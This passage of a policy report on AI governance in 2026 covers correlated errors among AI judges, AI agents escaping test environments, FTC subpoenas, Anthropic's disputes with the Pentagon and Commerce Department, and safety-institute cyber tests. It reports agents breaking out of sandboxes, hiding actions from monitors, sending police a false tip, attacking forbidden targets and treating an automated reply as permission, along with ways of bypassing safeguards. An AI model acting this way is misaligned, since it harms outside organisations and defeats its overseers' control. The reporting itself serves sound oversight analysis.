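This matters when one model has to check another. In a second experiment, nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct solutions. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, one judge from the Chinese company Alibaba gave a smaller model from the same family 71% and a Meta model 67%, although the Meta model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). A rival developer's model may therefore miss a fault because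 it has the same fault.

These experiments used models that are now old. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic and Grok 4.5 from xAI. Each model had to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases for which trusted judgements existed. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always occur together. Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation ρ among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

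n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the three companies' models, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4, so together they supplied less independent evidence than two unrelated judges would have.

The same result looks better when a second model is used to check the first. Suppose two models are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in 0.64% of cases. Hossain and colleagues found that the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as chance would predict, which raises the figure to about 5%. When the first model errs, the second also errs roughly six times out of ten and could catch the mistake in the other four. That makes the second model a useful check, but relying on it to stop an attack would be reckless.

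Adding weaker open-weight models made the panel more varied, because their errors had little in common with those of the frontier models. Six frontier models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five open-weight models raised this to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI trio. On 300 cases from a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, scoring 71.3% to the trio's 68.0%. More variety sometimes lowers accuracy, and a buyer can't reliably judge a panel's variety by its company names.

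One way to choose more varied models is to compare how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended questions and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models' texts shared. They then gave the models ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, pairs that wrote most alike had an average overlap of 0.167 in their wrong answers. Pairs that wrote least alike had 0.086, about half as much but still more than chance would explain. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a team of models chosen this way works better.

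*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that programs written by stronger models failed in ways more distinct from those of other models, whereas other studies find that better models fail more alike. Even so, its least similar pair of models scored 0.80 on a scale where 0 means independence, compared with up to 2.40 for weaker pairs. The result can also depend heavily on how answers are scored. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a comparison of models from six developers, the correlation between the models' errors on only 41 questions was 0.43 under one scoring method and 0.21 under another.

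*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher figure, a correlation of 0.77 when older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forecast 568 events. Part of this may arise because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

All this research concerns wrong answers, mostly to questions with a known solution, and none of it measures how often two models would break into the same company. But it suggests that assuming models fail independently because their makers compete is risky.

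### The pauses and the model that OpenAI held back

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (Miranda, 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and moved staff to safety and security work. It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. OpenAI attributes these measures partly to the breach and partly to the abilities of its coming model, Astra.

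Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs. It also paused some training, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents.

OpenAI's new precautions did not prevent another escape. In September, one of its research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI barred these models from the internet and had teams of agents look for remaining ways out. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI repaired.

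In a separate pilot review, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Hugging Face was therefore one of many outsiders affected, although a notice does not necessarily mean that an organisation suffered damage.

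The most impressive act of restraint came in late September, when OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it did so because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including one on honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what it had done. The same weaknesses had caused trouble at Hugging Face.

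OpenAI instead released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, a few days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI had gone several weeks without an improved flagship while competing with Anthropic for business customers. The delay seems to have had a practical effect, since GPT-6.2 Astra later exploited loopholes far less often than its rivals in Gray Swan's tests, although there is no comparable figure for the cancelled model. As with Meta's Muse, however, the company itself decided when the product was ready.

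### Investigators and customers

Nobody ordered these pauses, but the companies had reason to fear the authorities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an investigation in the summer, which CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* covered at the end of September. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency subpoenaed both companies in October. OpenAI had already paused twice and withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra by then, so the subpoenas cannot have caused those decisions, though the expectation of an inquiry might have contributed.

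Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and requests records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC also intends to question senior executives under oath. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in security tests hack someone. That would extend Nadella's principle of human responsibility to AI labs.

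The FTC relies mainly on the law against unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has used against companies that failed to protect consumers' data. That law applies more easily to a misleading promise to a customer than to a break-in at a company that bought nothing from the developer. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* also mentions a suit against OpenAI by the attorneys general of eight states, but that case concerns young people's safety and mental health. Engadget reports that the incidents continued in October, when Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

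There is little sign that customers left. Parekh puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion, matching a figure Axios attributed to unnamed sources in late September. Reports from mid-August had put it at just over $40 billion. Such a large rise within weeks is a reason to distrust the figures, but they don't suggest a boycott. Nor does OpenAI's new funding round, which values the company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg.

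Customers had no strong reason to leave, because the attack on Hugging Face did not affect their data or the service they paid for. They may still have worried about AI, but that concern might influence how they vote more than whether they keep a subscription. In a poll that CBS News cites, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

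### Restraint after the harm

Supporters of self-restraint can point to a real improvement at OpenAI. In the spring, the company kept running tests for weeks despite signs that agents had escaped their limits. In September it halted training within days of a much smaller escape, and a few days later it cancelled a planned release before any customer had used the model. It did this during a commercial race, without being ordered to and without a promise that Anthropic would wait. The simplest models of a race do not predict such behaviour, but models in which firms recognise a danger to themselves do.

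Critics can reply that the developers improved by making mistakes that harmed others. OpenAI learned from an intrusion into Hugging Face, which it calls a "warning shot", and Anthropic learned from intrusions that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The damage was limited this time, but the next developer to make such a mistake may have a more capable model.

The critics are right about the timing. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs for misbehaviour, but competition had not given it enough reason to monitor its security tests too. Hugging Face suffered much of the resulting harm, which is an example of an externality.

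It is less certain that a mandated standard would have done better. In the spring of 2026, developers assumed they could safely run dangerous models in a sealed test environment, and a regulator that borrowed its rules from the industry would probably have assumed the same. A law that applies only once a model is on the market might not have covered the tests. Even a public body that tests rival models itself, as Britain's AISI does, would have had to inspect the developers' testing arrangements as well as the models. But after July a regulator could have required every developer to monitor such tests, whereas OpenAI's new rule applies only to OpenAI.

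## Government as customer and as commander: Anthropic and Washington in 2026

Nadella expects the state to step in if AI proves as powerful as its makers claim. A government can intervene without passing a general law, by attaching conditions to what it buys or by giving orders to one company. In 2026 the American government tried both with Anthropic. In February the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the company drop two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, apparently because it feared users could bypass the models' safeguards.

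### Two limits in a military contract

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department of Defense gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used its models.

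In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei's objections were partly technical. He told Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans enough. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

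The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The dispute was therefore largely about who decides how the military may use Anthropic's product. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the department's case best, arguing that the armed forces cannot plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Voters can also remove a president, whereas they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive.

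Michael later described the restrictions as broader, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Terms that broad would have made the department's objection much stronger, but the California court found that only the two prohibitions were in dispute.

### The ultimatum and OpenAI's contract

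Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, labelling it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

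Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. He made a formal determination on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

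Axios reports that within hours of the ban, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists Anthropic's two prohibitions and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", and its prohibition on using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department can change that policy itself. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, but the published wording specifies a dated version only for the directive on testing autonomous weapons.

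The original surveillance clause prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information. On 2 March, OpenAI and the department added a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance, including surveillance using personal data bought from companies. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. Anthropic's public refusal may have helped OpenAI get these terms.

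OpenAI's wording on weapons is weaker than Anthropic's, but its technical protection is stronger. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs its own classifiers to check for prohibited uses, and its security-cleared staff stay involved, so it is hard to say whether the military ended up with a less safe arrangement. OpenAI also asked the department to offer every developer the same terms, and told the government that it should not label Anthropic a risk. Even so, the deal showed that the department could punish one developer for its limits and replace it the same day.

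### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

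On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", but the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not require hostile intent. The majority thought the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because Anthropic had criticised the department.

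Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence that persuaded the majority. Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. A refusal during an operation might lead to deaths. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that FASCSA also requires malicious intent.

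The concern about lives is reasonable, but the refusals are weak evidence for it. In the incident the government kept raising in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's models are black boxes too, so unpredictability alone cannot explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

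On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael said the same day that Anthropic's products were "definitely" still a risk. For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

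The Washington ruling could discourage developers from keeping safety limits in military contracts. Under one law, a supplier's honest refusal now counts as a supply-chain risk even if nobody suspects the supplier of sabotage.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on computer defence. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

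Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order rests on the Commerce Department's power to notify a single company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, and a provision for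 interim controls on emerging technology. Yet his order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual grounds for concern, but finds no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on this basis.

It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. A foreign user receives the model's answers but not its parameters, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of Claude's abilities by training their own models on many of its answers. According to the Harvard essay, this is probably not enough, because the rules do not count giving a foreigner in America the machine-readable version of a program as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

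An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. Members of Congress had already asked for the order's factual basis in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

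### How access returned

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government had acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon. The researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave other models the same task, and all of them could write the same code, including Anthropic's less capable Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. If these results are right, the government had removed Fable for something that models still on the market could also do. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

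Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The American testing institute, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Fortune (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

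In return, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, tell them quickly about serious ways to bypass its safeguards, and provide computing power for government tests. It also promised to work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry.

OpenAI soon faced similar demands. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive", and the company soon released the model widely. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. It is therefore unclear what would have happened if OpenAI had ignored the request.

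Axios also reports that industry and government had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass of safeguards must be before officials intervene. A source told Axios that such a measure might have prevented the export controls. President Biden had required companies to report safety tests, including tests of whether users could bypass safeguards, but Trump scrapped the requirement.

A few weeks after the order, Moonshot released Kimi K3 and then published its full parameters, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*. Lutnick could make Anthropic switch off Fable within hours, but he had no such power over downloaded copies of Kimi K3. The order may still have helped, because delaying the most dangerous model can be useful even while weaker ones remain available. An American safety law would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

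### The limits and merits of government demands

Purchasing conditions bind only companies that want the contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.1% of its annualised revenue in late 2026 on Parekh's figure. Losing it would hardly force a large developer to change its policy, which may explain why Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from defence contractors. Anthropic still kept its two limits. Lutnick's order was far more effective because refusing it could have led to prosecution.

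The Defense Department was also the customer that Anthropic's limits were meant to restrain, so it had little reason to ask for them. The Commerce Department wanted stronger safeguards, but its main concern was American security. Fortune reports that Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign hospital that wanted to use the model to repair its software had no say.

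Government orders are faster than legislation. Anthropic built and deployed a specific fix in less than three weeks, while Congress had not passed a general law after years of attempts. Officials could also address one technique in detail, which would be difficult in a statute. The resulting commitments also apply to future models, and the similar treatment of OpenAI suggests that separate orders can develop into something like a common standard.

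Such a bar would depend heavily on the officials who apply it. CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million, but the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out Trump's AI plan. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe models, but it objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this power should come from a law with a transparent process "grounded in technical facts".

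Government purchasing can work more predictably. Under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies must meet common security requirements. Claude received authorisation at a high level in June 2025.

| | "Any lawful use" clause | June access order | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Companies selling AI to the Defense Department | Anthropic | Companies selling cloud services to federal agencies |
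| What they have to do | Permit any lawful use | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Meet security requirements |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of the contract; Anthropic also faced a wider ban | Civil and criminal penalties | No authorisation for federal use |
| Could companies prepare? | From January 2026 | No | Yes |

A supplier cannot undercut its rivals by offering agencies less security than FedRAMP requires. But FedRAMP covers data and computer security, not whether a model will help a criminal or escape from a test. The government could also require outside safety testing of the frontier models it buys, and developers might then use the same safeguards for all their customers to avoid maintaining two versions. A developer that sells only to consumers could still ignore the requirement, and a later administration could reverse it without Congress, just as Hegseth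 used a memorandum to require fewer limits from every AI supplier.

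## Safety institutes: one test for rival models

Purchase conditions and emergency orders make AI safer only if officials can tell how dangerous a model is. When Lutnick restricted Fable in June, the government had no agreed scale for comparing it with rival models. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models and develops testing methods, could provide one by giving competing developers' models the same task. Its results could also help customers, who can't discover a model's most dangerous abilities through ordinary use.

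### Two institutes without legal powers

Britain and the United States each founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In December 2024 they published the results of their joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. Both governments dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, with a focus on crime and national security rather than bias or free speech. It continued to study loss of control over AI and set out its technical approach in March 2025.

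The American change went further. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also told it to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and to protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The last task is awkward for a body that is supposed to judge those companies' products impartially.

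CAISI is much smaller than Britain's AISI. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at $15 million for 2026 and says AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. These comparisons imply that AISI's budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million.

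The higher American figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the $10 million from Congress. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year. It started from the tasks that Lutnick and Trump's AI plan gave the centre and worked out how many people each would take, at about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Developing tests and standards is the largest item, at $24.6 million. The tasks total $52 million, and managers, support staff, contracts and computing power make up the rest of the $84 million.

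IFP thinks CAISI could run basic tests and little else on $26 million. The president's budget request for 2027 was $27 million. IFP is campaigning for more money. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also argues for more, and puts the cost of an enlarged centre at $67 million to $155 million. More money would not solve every problem. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that people who can test AI earn far more in private companies.

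Neither institute can demand access to a model or stop its release. Both get access through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency, whose *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that it can measure what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes a similar partnership with AISI.

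### One simulated attack for every model

AISI's tests of hacking ability score rival models on the same scale. The simpler tests are 95 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the tasks on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The older GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

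A model can be good at separate tasks and still fail to combine them into an attack. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulation of a company's network in which a complete intrusion takes 32 steps. The test works as follows:

1. AISI puts each model in the same simulated network with the same final goal.
2. The model works on its own. It has to explore the network, break in and move from one system to the next.
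3. AISI records how many of the 32 steps the model completes.
4. AISI repeats the test, usually ten times, because a model that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, in 3 of its 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 was the second, with 2 of 10 at first, a figure AISI later put at 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

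The improvement from 3 to 6 may be partly luck. If two equally good models each had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, their totals over ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is more informative because it also counts the steps completed in failed attempts.

The averages separated the models more clearly in July, when AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. A post on Damus, a social network, says that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared before Moonshot was due to publish the model's parameters. The institutes could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing them, but they gave defenders early notice of the capabilities of a model that anyone would soon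 be able to download.

AISI then built a harder test, Zero Energy, with a better-defended network and no deliberately planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the test took five months to build and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

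The models had several advantages that a real attacker might lack. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a mistake in configuring it gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the design, said the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still told organisations to reassess their risks.

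### Does the model keep to its instructions?

A model that can break into a network won't necessarily do so without permission. In September AISI published a comparison of how three OpenAI models behaved in a simulated security test that allowed only certain targets. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on forbidden targets in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the simulation involved no live systems. When AISI clarified the limits in its instructions, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it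 to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own safety report had been more favourable to Astra, describing it as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the figures behind this view. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol.

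Both findings can be correct. Ordinary coding work seldom gives a model a reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI designed its test around situations like those in earlier incidents. But a customer who read only OpenAI's summary would have learned that the new model was better behaved, without learning where it was worse. An outside tester is valuable because it chooses different questions than the developer does.

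### From a measurement to a common bar

AISI's 29.2% is a measurement, and nobody has said what percentage would be too high. To turn such a test into a common bar, a government would need an agreed threshold, a duty on every frontier developer to be tested, access on comparable terms, and a consequence for failing. In late 2026 Britain and the United States had little of this:

| What a common bar needs | Britain | United States |
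|---|---|---|
| An agreed threshold | AISI publishes scores without a pass mark | Agencies define which models to test, but have published no pass mark |
| A duty to be tested | None | None |
| Comparable access | Partly, through separate agreements | Partly, through separate agreements |
| A consequence for failing | AISI cannot impose one | None tied to a test, although officials may threaten a developer |

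The United States came closest to setting a threshold with Trump's executive order of 2 June. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". That threshold determines which models the government would like to examine, but it doesn't set a standard for passing the test.

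The White House completed the voluntary testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, its measures or its start date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret. Scale AI, which developed a chemistry test with CAISI, points out in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models learn widely available tests, so high scores no longer mean much. There is less reason to hide the pass mark, because a developer that knows it can prepare safeguards before its model is finished.

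Zero Energy also shows how quickly a test written into law could become outdated. If Parliament had made it the legal limit for 2026, models would have exceeded that limit the first time AISI used the test. A regulator that could replace its tests without new legislation would cope better. It would also have to decide what a high score means. Banning every model that can break into a network would deprive defenders of useful tools, so a more sensible rule would require stronger, separately tested safeguards for models above a certain level of ability.

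Cost is a weak objection to compulsory testing. Wilson (2024) estimated in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* that a good set of pre-release tests cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated cost of training Google's Gemini. Tests have since become more elaborate, but training has also become more expensive. A developer racing its rivals is more likely to object to the weeks of waiting for the result. A private auditor working under state law, or a tester funded by the industry, would need the same four conditions before its results could bind anyone.

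### Findings that mattered and findings that did not

An institute can sometimes get a fault repaired even when its findings carry no legal consequence. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with a way of misleading the agent could have taken control of the systems it was using and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI said it fixed both flaws within one business day.

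AISI appears to have had a similar effect on safeguards against misuse. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from DSIT, the British technology ministry, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a general method of bypassing a model's safeguards, but needed several hours a generation of models later. AISI works with developers to strengthen safeguards, although the developers were improving them anyway and nobody can say how much of the gain is due to AISI. The testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they tested, and the strength of those safeguards varied between companies.

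Repairs like these are cheap and spare the developer embarrassment. CAISI had much less influence when the stakes were higher. According to Transformer, CAISI staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order took it offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The tests apparently had little effect on the decision, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders who differed in how much they wanted to help the industry.

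GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. AISI tested it before its public release and found a serious weakness, yet OpenAI began to release it on 3 September. OpenAI kept its standard safeguards on, and AISI notes that they are designed to block the behaviour it observed. OpenAI alone decided that this was an adequate response, though it may have been right.

The timing of publication also limits what customers can do with the results. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but published the Zero Energy results two weeks after the model went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards and that wider access to its cybersecurity functions required an additional check.

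### The international network

Several other governments have similar bodies, and they cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One of its joint exercises tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, with contributions from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. A single country would struggle to do this well, because the testing needs native speakers of each language who can recognise a harmful answer.

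A third exercise, on AI agents, covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. If institutes agree on how to run and score such tests, a developer may not have to repeat similar work for every government, and a weak result in one country will be harder to dismiss in another.

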